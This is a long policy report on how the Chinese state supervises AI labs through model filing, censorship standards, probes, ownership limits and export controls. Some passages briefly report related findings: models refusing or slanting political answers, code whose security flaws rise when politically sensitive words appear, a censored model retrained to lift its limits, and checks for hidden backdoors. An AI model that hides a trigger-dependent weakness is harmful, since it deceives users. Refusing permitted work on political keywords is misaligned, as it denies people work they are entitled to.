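The 2025 standard kept the older document's thresholds but added checks for hidden backdoors in a model and rules for models that run on phones. Its main requirements no longer include a ban on training with information that Chinese law blocks, or a passage telling labs to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons. Dropping that passage did not remove a test, because the older document set no pass mark for any of those dangers. Little of the filing test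 concerns catastrophic risks.

### Who does the testing

Under the 2024 document, the lab either does the assessment itself or hires an agency to do it. If the lab does it, the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part must sign the report. One person may sign in two roles. The signatures let officials hold specific people responsible if the results are false.

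Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported that staff at the CAC's local offices put batches of questions, many about political subjects and Xi Jinping, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. This second round is much less transparent than the first. A lab can use the published thresholds to mark its own answers, but they don't specify which questions officials will ask or how many bad answers officials will accept. The Hangzhou company that had to guess why it failed was presumably stuck at this stage.

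Supervision continues after launch. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Providers that discover illegal output must also stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. The 2023 draft gave them three months to retrain, but the final version sets no deadline.

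In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The rule on personal data, for example, requires a lab to get consent from each person whose personal information appears in its training data, unless another legal exception applies. It is hard to see how any lab training on much of the internet could collect that consent.

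### Later rules

Regulators have since added duties on how people use AI and its output. The labelling rules of September 2025 require providers to put visible labels on generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in each file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. In February 2026 the CAC began a crackdown on false information spread without AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

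The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 supports research on algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is addressed to the state and creates no new duty for labs by itself, but it gives regulators a firmer basis for the next set of rules.

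New rules on human-like chatbots, which Han Kun lists among the 2026 measures, regulate product design in more detail. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over when a user talks about suicide. The rules matter more to MiniMax, which runs popular apps for chatting with invented characters, than to DeepSeek. One human-like service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026.

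### What happens to the answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate.

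A model might avoid a subject because it learned from Chinese internet text that had already been censored, even if nobody at the lab intended this. Or the lab may have trained it to avoid the subject. Pan and Xu asked their questions in both Chinese and English, and found that the country a model came from made more difference than the language of the question. This suggests deliberate training, since the English text that Chinese labs use is much less censored.

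Refusals are easier to measure than slant. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The center belongs to a government that competes with China, and someone there had to decide which narratives were misleading. Still, one would expect this result if models must pass a test that penalises refusing questions about Chinese history.

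None of these studies isolates the effect of filing. Chinese labs would censor their models to some extent even without the filing requirement, because the law makes them responsible for illegal content. Comparing a model before and after its lab prepared it for filing would measure the effect better, but no lab has published such a comparison.

What users see also depends on where the model runs. In January 2025 the American magazine Wired tested DeepSeek's R1 in DeepSeek's app, on an American company's servers and on Wired's own computer. In the app, R1 began a long answer about how the authorities treat Chinese journalists, and then an apology replaced the whole answer. That filter is in the app, so people who download the model don't get it. They still get whatever the lab trained into the model, and Wired found some political slant in the downloaded versions too.

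Users can also remove some of the censorship built into a downloaded model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 subjects censored in China. A hosted Chinese service thus has at least two layers of censorship, while a downloaded model has one, which a company can weaken by retraining. There don't seem to be good figures on how much each layer censors.

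Training a model to satisfy the CAC may also make it worse at work that has nothing to do with politics. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable R1 by asking it to write code. The code had serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code that mentioned Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had planned this. Its guess was that training the model to follow Chinese content rules had given it bad associations with certain words.

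### Adoption abroad

In *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (ChinaFile, 2026), the reporter Wenhao Ma argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete on the world market despite censorship. Many observers had expected censorship to keep Chinese models from competing with Western ones when Baidu presented Ernie Bot in 2023 and showed only recorded sessions.

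This seems right about adoption. A company in Jakarta that wants to sort invoices doesn't care how its model handles questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and if it downloads an open-weight model, it also avoids the app's filter. A model can be evasive on a few hundred subjects and still be excellent at programming, so the pessimists of 2023 were wrong to treat a political handicap as a general one.

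But wide adoption doesn't show that censorship is harmless. The labs spend staff time on keyword lists and question banks, while their foreign competitors can use that time for other work. Buyers may also accept a model's flaws because its price is low. Students abroad who use a Chinese model for history homework may pick up a slanted account without knowing it, and the more popular the model is, the more students are exposed.

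The CAC has less leverage over a lab that earns most of its money abroad, because the lab loses less if officials delay its chatbot in China. Few founders would want to test that leverage, since the same officials can make trouble for the lab in other ways.

### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC used its powers against two of the best-known labs, and the evidence came from an American competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation (training their own models on the output of a stronger one) without permission: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

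Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported. The September report described far more traffic, about 190 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic also said in that report that Moonshot had silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as if they came from Kimi. That claim was bound to alarm Chinese officials. Over ten days Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests this way, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests contained sensitive data, in one case working login details tied to a Russian defence agency.

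Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cited people with knowledge of the matter as saying that the CAC was investigating. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) relays a post by Jing Yang, one of the two reporters, saying that the CAC had summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials had questioned staff at both. As of 22 September, the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

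Other outlets add detail but seem to rely on the same original report. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says that officials visited the companies' offices and interviewed executives to find out how serious the leak was. The officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had become visible to the American side. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) says that some of the users' requests concerned military sites, and that the authorities were examining whether the companies had broken Chinese law on data transfers. Rahmoune's *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (2026) says that other Chinese AI companies then began their own audits.

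The evidence has two weak points. The account of the investigation comes from a single newsroom citing anonymous sources, although that newsroom also reported the story of DeepSeek's passports. The account of the forwarding comes from Anthropic, which competes with both labs and wants them to stop. Anthropic can see what reached its servers, but it has to infer who sent it. The CAC's reported interest makes the claim only slightly more believable, since a regulator would want to look into such an allegation even if it were false.

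The choice of targets is strong evidence of the CAC's priorities. Anthropic attributed these volumes to the five companies with the most reported traffic.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | Not given |
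| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | Not given |

The CAC investigated the two labs whose cases included examples of exposed user data, which fits a regulator that polices the movement of data out of China. If it had objected to distillation, Alibaba would have been the obvious company to investigate, but according to Stan, Alibaba was not the focus. There is no sign that the CAC told any lab to stop learning from American models.

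The allegation also exposes a gap in filing. The CAC examines the model a lab submits, but if Moonshot's users in China were getting answers from Claude, they were using a model that had never been through the test. The 2024 document required a service built on another company's model to use a filed one, and Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers from illegally passing users' input to others. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot could have broken both rules for months, and the regulator seems to have learned of it from a foreign company's website. If the state directed its labs closely, it would probably have known earlier.

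But on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation and said that the Chinese government might know about it, according to Sputnik's summary of their statement. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations. The investigation doesn't disprove the American claim, because officials could have known about the distillation without knowing that users' private data was part of it.

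The labs kept releasing models during the investigation. DeepSeek's October update and Moonshot's new Kimi both came out within six weeks of the first report of it. If the CAC forbids labs to forward users' requests abroad, they will lose a cheap source of training material, and Anthropic will get part of what it wanted.

### How far into a lab filing reaches

Filing mainly affects two of the seven decision areas, release and data. On release, this is supervision, because the lab picks the model and the regulator checks it. The standard also covers training data. The 5% rule can exclude whole sources, and under a vaguer clause labs should use a "reasonable" mix of Chinese and foreign material. This is still supervision, because officials rule sources out and the lab chooses among the rest.

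Filing has a smaller effect on customers. A lab without a filing can't sell to the general public in China, though it can still supply a model to a company for internal use. Filing has little effect on staff or capital. The standard requires labs to train and examine the people who label their data, but the CAC doesn't appoint them, and the Interim Measures leave foreign investment to other laws.

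No published rule in this system requires a lab to build a particular model or give up a line of research, and in practice labs are mostly free to set their own research aims. But a lab preparing for filing has to treat the safety of its model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training, which leaves its engineers less time for other work.

The 2024 document required labs to assess how secure and steady their chip supply was, and recommended chips with certain security features. The 2025 standard leaves both clauses out of its requirements. The remaining provision, Article 6 of the Interim Measures, encourages the use of "safe and reliable" chips but sets no penalty for choosing Nvidia's.

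## Who may own, fund or buy a lab?

The filing rules don't cover who owns a lab, but officials have taken an interest in DeepSeek's investors since at least March 2025. The Information reported that Zhejiang officials screened investors before they could meet the company's management. No other news outlet seems to have confirmed this, and it is unclear whether the officials turned anyone away.

The screening can't have hurt DeepSeek much at the time, because Liang Wenfeng wasn't looking for money. He had refused outside investors for years, and after R1 he probably had more meeting requests than he wanted. It would have burdened Moonshot more, because Moonshot has to raise money regularly. Rejecting some investors is supervision, as long as the lab can still choose among several others.

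### The sale of Manus

The fullest case of the state controlling who owns an AI company is that of Manus, which isn't a frontier lab but makes agents that run on models other companies trained. Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Manus launched its product in March 2025. Two months later the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025.

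MOFCOM announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the NDRC summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

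On 27 April the NDRC announced that it had prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The announcement, as carried in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reason. It also doesn't name Meta, as *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) points out.

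Meta complied with the order, although the Chinese government had no authority over its offices in California. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase. *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026) reported that in early September the company was running independently again under its original founders. It is unclear how much the founders paid, or whether Xiao and Ji may now leave China.

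Meta had its own reasons to give in to the order. Two founders of the company it had bought could not leave China, and Chinese exporters buy a large share of Meta's advertising. A buyer with neither problem might have fought the order, but officials could still have made the company much less valuable by keeping the founders in China.

By this report's definitions, the order was supervision of capital, and about as severe as supervision gets. Officials barred one foreign buyer, and the company went back to its founders, who may not have wanted it back. As far as has been reported, officials did not pick another owner or tell Manus what to build.

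### The reach of the Manus order

The NDRC acted under rules on foreign investment in China, although Manus was by then a Singapore company. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector since those rules took effect in 2021.

The American law firm O'Melveny notes that officials forbade the purchase of a "project" rather than a named company, which allowed them to look past the Singapore registration to the business that began in China. O'Melveny concludes that moving abroad does not protect a company if its core technology, founders or research facilities come from mainland China or keep ties to it.

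The NDRC gave no reasons, so founders don't know which tie to China mattered. Manus had already closed its Chinese offices. If where the technology was first developed is enough, a company that started in Wuhan can never count as foreign for this purpose. A lab such as DeepSeek, with its researchers and servers in China, could not sell itself to an American company without permission.

### Order No. 837

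State Council Order No. 837, in force since 1 July 2026, is aimed at the earlier step, the move to Singapore. It regulates investment in foreign businesses by people and organisations in China. The State Council approved it on 17 April, while the Manus review was still open and ten days before the NDRC issued its order on Manus.

Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, sets out what changed:

- The old rules mainly covered companies. The new ones also cover individuals who live in China.
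- "Investment" now includes financing, guarantees, indirect holdings and gaining control or management rights.
- National security gets a review of its own. Before, it was one consideration when the NDRC and MOFCOM approved a project.
- Article 13 applies export and data controls to the staff, training and technical advice that accompany an investment.
- Violators face civil and criminal liability and possible bans on future activity, as well as the older administrative penalties.

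Under the order, the government may also make investors sell their shares. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes this as the first comprehensive legal basis for undoing completed overseas deals. That suggests the legal basis for undoing the Manus sale was somewhat weak, though the sale was still undone.

If the order had been in force in the summer of 2025, when the founders of Manus were setting up a parent company abroad, their plan would probably have counted as outbound investment even though they were individuals. Officials could have reviewed it before any engineer left Beijing and before Meta made an offer. For the state, this is much better than trying to act against a company that has already left. It is also stricter than the platform campaign, when regulators mostly acted afterwards.

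The passage of the order that Reuters quotes covers only technology that China already bars from export, so it wouldn't apply to an engineer who moves abroad without taking any. Reuters reports a broader ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval. Officials would decide what counts as taking technology, and the order doesn't specify which kinds of deal threaten national security.

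### American investors

In late April 2026, around the time of the Manus order, the NDRC privately told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital in funding rounds without explicit clearance. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) describes the instruction and attributes it to the Manus sale. The guidance is informal, and it is not known how a lab would apply for clearance or whether any has.

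The instruction probably changed less than it seems to. The US government had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, so most American money was already unavailable. When Lazarus wrote in May, Moonshot was raising $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. Its valuation had risen to $30 billion by mid-June, which shows no sign of harm from losing American investors.

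Officials are also pressing companies to replace offshore parent companies with Chinese ones. Many Chinese start-ups are owned through a holding company in the Cayman Islands because foreign investors prefer to hold shares there. The securities regulator now wants companies that list in Hong Kong to be incorporated in China, according to the law firm Withers. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same. Once the parent is Chinese, officials who object to a shareholder no longer have to deal with a company outside China.

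### DeepSeek's June round

Liang strengthened his own position before letting in new investors. In April 2026 DeepSeek raised its registered capital (the sum used to calculate ownership stakes in Chinese companies) from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang took up all of the increase. Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, reported from the company register that his direct stake rose from 1% to 34%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, alter its capital or merge it, so anyone with more than a third can block all of these.

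DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June. Its founder, Liang, was the largest backer, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of around 50 billion, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). First reports had expected the Big Fund, the state fund that finances Chinese chipmakers, to lead the round, and Lazarus wrote in May that it was doing so, but this turned out to be wrong.

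On 15 June, The Information published the first report of the closing, which the Chinese outlet IT Home summarised the next day. Two people familiar with the deal told The Information that investors received a share of the profits but no votes, had to hold their stakes for five years and should not expect board seats. The one exception they named was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, with votes and without the five-year lock-up.

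The company register supports part of this. After a change on 14 July, it listed two new shareholders, an investors' partnership with 8.52% and the AI fund with 0.28%. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) lists the partnership's members, led by the internet company Tencent with over 33% of the partnership and the battery maker CATL with about 17%, including a linked fund. The AI fund therefore invested directly, while the others invested through the partnership. The register does not show the votes or the lock-up, so those claims still rest on The Information's two sources.

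Readers can check the reported sums against the registered stakes, because the money paid divided by the share received gives the company's value.

| Investor | Reported payment | Share of DeepSeek | Implied value of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 0.28% | About 357 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 33% of 8.52%, or 2.8% | About 356 billion yuan |
| CATL and linked fund | 5 billion yuan | 16.7% of 8.52%, or 1.4% | About 351 billion yuan |

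At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, 0.28% is worth 0.98 billion, close to the reported 1 billion. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) used the disclosures of two small investors to estimate a valuation of 320 to 350 billion. One of Jiang's sources put it at about 400 billion, which fits the register less well. At 350 billion, the partnership and the fund together would have paid about 31 billion yuan, and Liang's 20 billion brings the total to just over 50 billion. These figures are consistent, but it is unclear what Liang received for his 20 billion, because all the capital added in July went to the two outside shareholders.

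### The October round

Talks on a second round began within weeks, but on 25 July DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. It did so partly because Liang was annoyed that his remarks to the first investors about China's lag in AI and its reliance on Nvidia chips had apparently leaked, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Officials may also have disliked the remarks, but nobody has reported that they asked for the pause.

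The round went ahead in October and raised nearly $16 billion, more than twice the first. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counted "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" among the investors. In November the register showed a second partnership holding 17.3% of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the deal at about 615.5 billion yuan.

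The register also gives each member's share of the new partnership, as listed in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). Multiplying each share by 17.3% gives that state-linked investor's stake in DeepSeek itself. The AI fund's figure assumes that the fund bought nothing more in October, in which case the new shares diluted its stake.

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Implied stake in DeepSeek | Holds DeepSeek shares directly? |
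|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | No |
| An arm of CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% | No |
| A fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% | No |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% | No |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | None | 0.23% | Yes |

China Mobile's economic stake in DeepSeek is more than five times the AI fund's, but the shareholder is a partnership, and a company 99% owned by Liang acts for it as managing partner. So China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, seems to have invested about 8 billion yuan on terms that leave the votes with DeepSeek's founder.

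杨 also reports a small conflict between a state investor and the founder. The investor had a rule against entering structures of this kind and ended up outside the round. Other investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek checked the backers behind each fund and rejected at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Provincial officials had reportedly done the screening in March 2025, but by late 2026 DeepSeek was doing its own. It isn't known whether officials also saw the list of backers.

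This is fairly good evidence of Liang's bargaining power, because the two sides wanted different things and the state investor lost. But the investor may have been a minor local fund, and its missing a deal doesn't show that a founder could defy a ministry's order. Demand for the shares also far exceeded supply, which would let almost any founder be rude to investors.

### Golden shares

The AI fund's holding looks at first like a "golden share", a stake of about 1% with special rights attached, usually a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. These rights give the holder far more influence than an ordinary stake of that size would. In an early example, People's Daily took 1% of an internet company and a veto over content.

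State-linked entities have taken 1% stakes in subsidiaries of two companies with frontier teams, ByteDance and Alibaba. In April 2021 an entity owned by state bodies, including a fund under the CAC, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for the short-video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. In January 2023 another entity tied to the CAC's fund took 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business.

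In both cases the stake is in a company that distributes news or video to the Chinese public, and the holder is close to the regulator of online content. This suggests the stakes are meant to control what users see. A director at ByteDance's subsidiary may also hear about the Seed team's work, but there are no reports of a director influencing it.

No start-up lab is publicly known to have a golden share. The AI fund has a tiny stake in the DeepSeek company that employs the researchers, where a veto would be more serious than one over a video app. IT Home lists the fund's privileges as direct ownership, ordinary votes and freedom from the lock-up, with no mention of a veto or a board seat. But a special right could exist without outsiders knowing, because DeepSeek's articles of association and any side agreement with the fund are private. The special treatment the fund is known to have received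 is one reason not to rule this out.

### State money in the other labs

DeepSeek has less state money behind it than some of its rivals. *Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, traces the shareholders of five start-up labs to their ultimate owners as of 6 August 2026, before DeepSeek's second funding round.

| Lab | Founders' position | State holdings |
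|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang has an 81.6% economic interest and the votes | 0.28%, held by the AI fund |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie's vehicles hold 22.7% of shares but control the votes | No figure given |
| StepFun | Register out of date | Shanghai state vehicles joined the January 2026 round; no figure yet |

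The eighteen bodies put money into investment funds, which bought shares in Moonshot and many other companies. None of the eighteen is among Moonshot's thirteen direct shareholders. The largest of the eighteen is the national social security fund, with 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau, with 2.7%. The smaller ones include the city government of Yangzhou, with 1%.

These holdings fall far short of control. A pension fund that invests through a private manager wants a return and may barely know that it owns part of a lab. To change Moonshot's research, the Yangzhou government would have to persuade a fund manager, who would then have to persuade Yang. He has a majority, so even all eighteen bodies together could not outvote him. Z.ai is more exposed to state influence than Moonshot, although the state's share is smaller, because its founders' group holds less than a third and would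 need allies in a contested vote. But no such vote is on record, and government bodies and Tsinghua together hold only 8.4%.

WireScreen specifies that its percentages describe ownership of the Chinese operating company, which can differ a lot from ownership of the whole group if a lab has an offshore parent. The firm calculated most of the figures from filings. The two for Z.ai's state holdings are more reliable because they come from Z.ai's listing prospectus.

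State money is also very common in Chinese technology. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A lab that raises billions of yuan at home will end up with some state money whether or not any official has plans for that lab. For example, four of China's big state banks indirectly hold a very small share of DeepSeek through their stakes in a national fund for green development. State money in a lab is therefore very weak evidence of state direction, and the terms of the investment are better evidence.

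### A seat, or an outvoted shareholder?

Some American politicians see the shareholdings as a sign that the state commands the labs. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wrote that state funds and state-owned shareholders help sustain Chinese labs through heavy losses, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". The AI fund's terms give this view some support, because Tencent paid ten times as much as the fund and got no vote. Either the fund insisted on better terms or Liang thought it wise to offer them, and both would mean that a national fund has a standing that doesn't come from its money alone.

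A direct shareholder also has a right to information. Under Chinese company law, any shareholder in a limited company such as DeepSeek may read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the board's resolutions, and may ask to see the accounts. The fund can therefore find out how much DeepSeek spends and on what. China Mobile has no such right against DeepSeek, since it is only a member of a partnership. This access is probably more useful to the state than the vote, but it may not last. DeepSeek has to become a joint-stock company before it can list in Shanghai, and a shareholder in a joint-stock company needs a 3% stake to demand the account books.

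The fund's vote gives it almost no power. To block a major decision, it would need more than a third of the votes, well over a hundred times what it has. If Liang bought no new shares in October, his own interest fell to about 67%, and the two investors' partnerships he reportedly manages add another 24 percentage points. He could therefore pass any resolution without outside support.

The sceptics are right that Liang has formal control of DeepSeek. He might still listen to the fund, because ignoring a shareholder backed by the central government is risky even if it holds only 0.23% of the company. But the same officials could phone him if the fund owned no shares, so the stake adds little to the pressure they could already apply.

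The government undid the sale of Manus even though the company had no known state shareholder, while DeepSeek's several state shareholders accepted its founder's terms. The state's power over the ownership of AI companies comes mostly from its power to approve and forbid. It will soon have another chance to use that power, because DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 杨, and both the exchange and the securities regulator must approve any listing there.

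### Which decisions ownership reaches

Officials control a lab's funding and ownership more tightly than anything else about it. They can stop a lab from selling itself to a foreigner, taking American money or moving its parent company abroad, and labs have no practical way around these limits. This is supervision because a lab can still choose among Chinese investors, and DeepSeek had so many that it turned some away. It would become direction if officials forced an investor on a lab, as Shandong's government did to Rizhao Steel. The AI fund's participation in the June round comes closest, but nobody has reported that Liang tried to keep the fund out.

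The same rules also restrict staff. Order No. 837 limits the transfer of engineers abroad, and the NDRC kept two founders in China while it reviewed their company. Shareholders may also come to influence who a lab's customers are. Several of the internet companies in DeepSeek's second funding round plan to do business with it, and China Mobile and China Telecom could become large buyers of its models.

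DeepSeek's shareholders seem unable to change its research aims. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors in May that the company was only interested in making its models more intelligent and would do whatever that took. They invested anyway, without the votes to overrule him. MiniMax's founder has similar protection. StepFun is the lab most worth watching, because Shanghai's state investors bought in just before it restructured its shareholdings, and the size of their stake is not yet public.

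## What may a lab release or send abroad?

A lab can remain Chinese-owned and still send its technology abroad, for example by publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters), installing a private copy for a bank in Dubai or licensing its training methods to a partner in Singapore. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM proposed adding large models and related technology to China's list of controlled technology exports, and told exporters to start registering certain deals the same day. The draft is much milder on open-weight models than the ideas officials had discussed with the labs that summer.

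### The summer talks

Most of what is known about those discussions comes from one Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried on 8 July. MOFCOM had led meetings with big technology companies over the previous month, and NDRC officials attended. Reuters relied on three anonymous people familiar with the talks, but not all three confirmed every detail.

| Reported detail | Sources |
|---|---|
| The talks concerned limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part | Three |
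| Participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models | Two |
| The limits might apply only to future models | Two |
| Officials raised treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law | One |
| Officials raised new limits on who may fund AI start-ups | One |

Officials were only floating these ideas, and it was unclear whether any would take effect. The two government bodies and the three companies did not respond to Reuters. The meetings probably happened, since three people described them and MOFCOM later said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. The ideas in the last two rows are much less certain.

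Reuters couldn't find out how the limits would work, but pointed to a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised their three-tier proposal for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only make a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay off the public internet or stay inside China. The summary is weak evidence of what MOFCOM wanted, because the experts were making suggestions and the court doesn't write export rules.

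### The October draft

China already had a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. According to CSET, which translated the July 2025 edition, nobody may export a "prohibited" technology under any circumstances. Exporting a "restricted" one requires permission, and other laws set out how officials decide whether to grant it. The 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

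MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, agents (software that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks), computing clusters and information processing. Of all 40 additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

The magazine South Wind Window sets out the thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Together with MOFCOM's own examples, they give this division.

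| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Models, by strength | None | The core technology of a model that meets any one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels |
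| Cyber tools | AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Hardware | None | Some chip design and the fast links between chips in large clusters |

Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, covering data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) translates the term as "national key sensitive data". A model trained on core data could not leave China, whatever its size, but a very large model trained on ordinary web pages could.

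The three strength thresholds are training with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. A model can meet the parameter threshold but fall well short of the compute threshold if it uses only a small part of its parameters for each word, as many large models do. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of words or word-pieces in the training text. By that estimate, a model that has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion word-pieces needs about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is about a seventh of the compute threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its size.

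South Wind Window lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the third threshold because the magazine counts it in the global top ten. That threshold is odd for a law, since a model could enter or leave the top ten because of what other companies release, and it is unclear whose ranking would count.

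The agent thresholds are lower than they seem. An agent can qualify for the restricted list by splitting a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and at least 90% success on the individual steps. If the steps succeed or fail independently, an agent with a 90% success rate per step completes all 20 about 12% of the time. The list could therefore include agents that few customers would trust with a long job.

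### What the labs could still do freely

What a lab may send abroad depends largely on whether restricted technology leaves China, which MOFCOM's spokesperson called the core question. A customer in Jakarta who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou gets answers, but the model stays in China.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an app, a website, rented software or an API (a link between the customer's software and the lab's servers) | Outside the controls |
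| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
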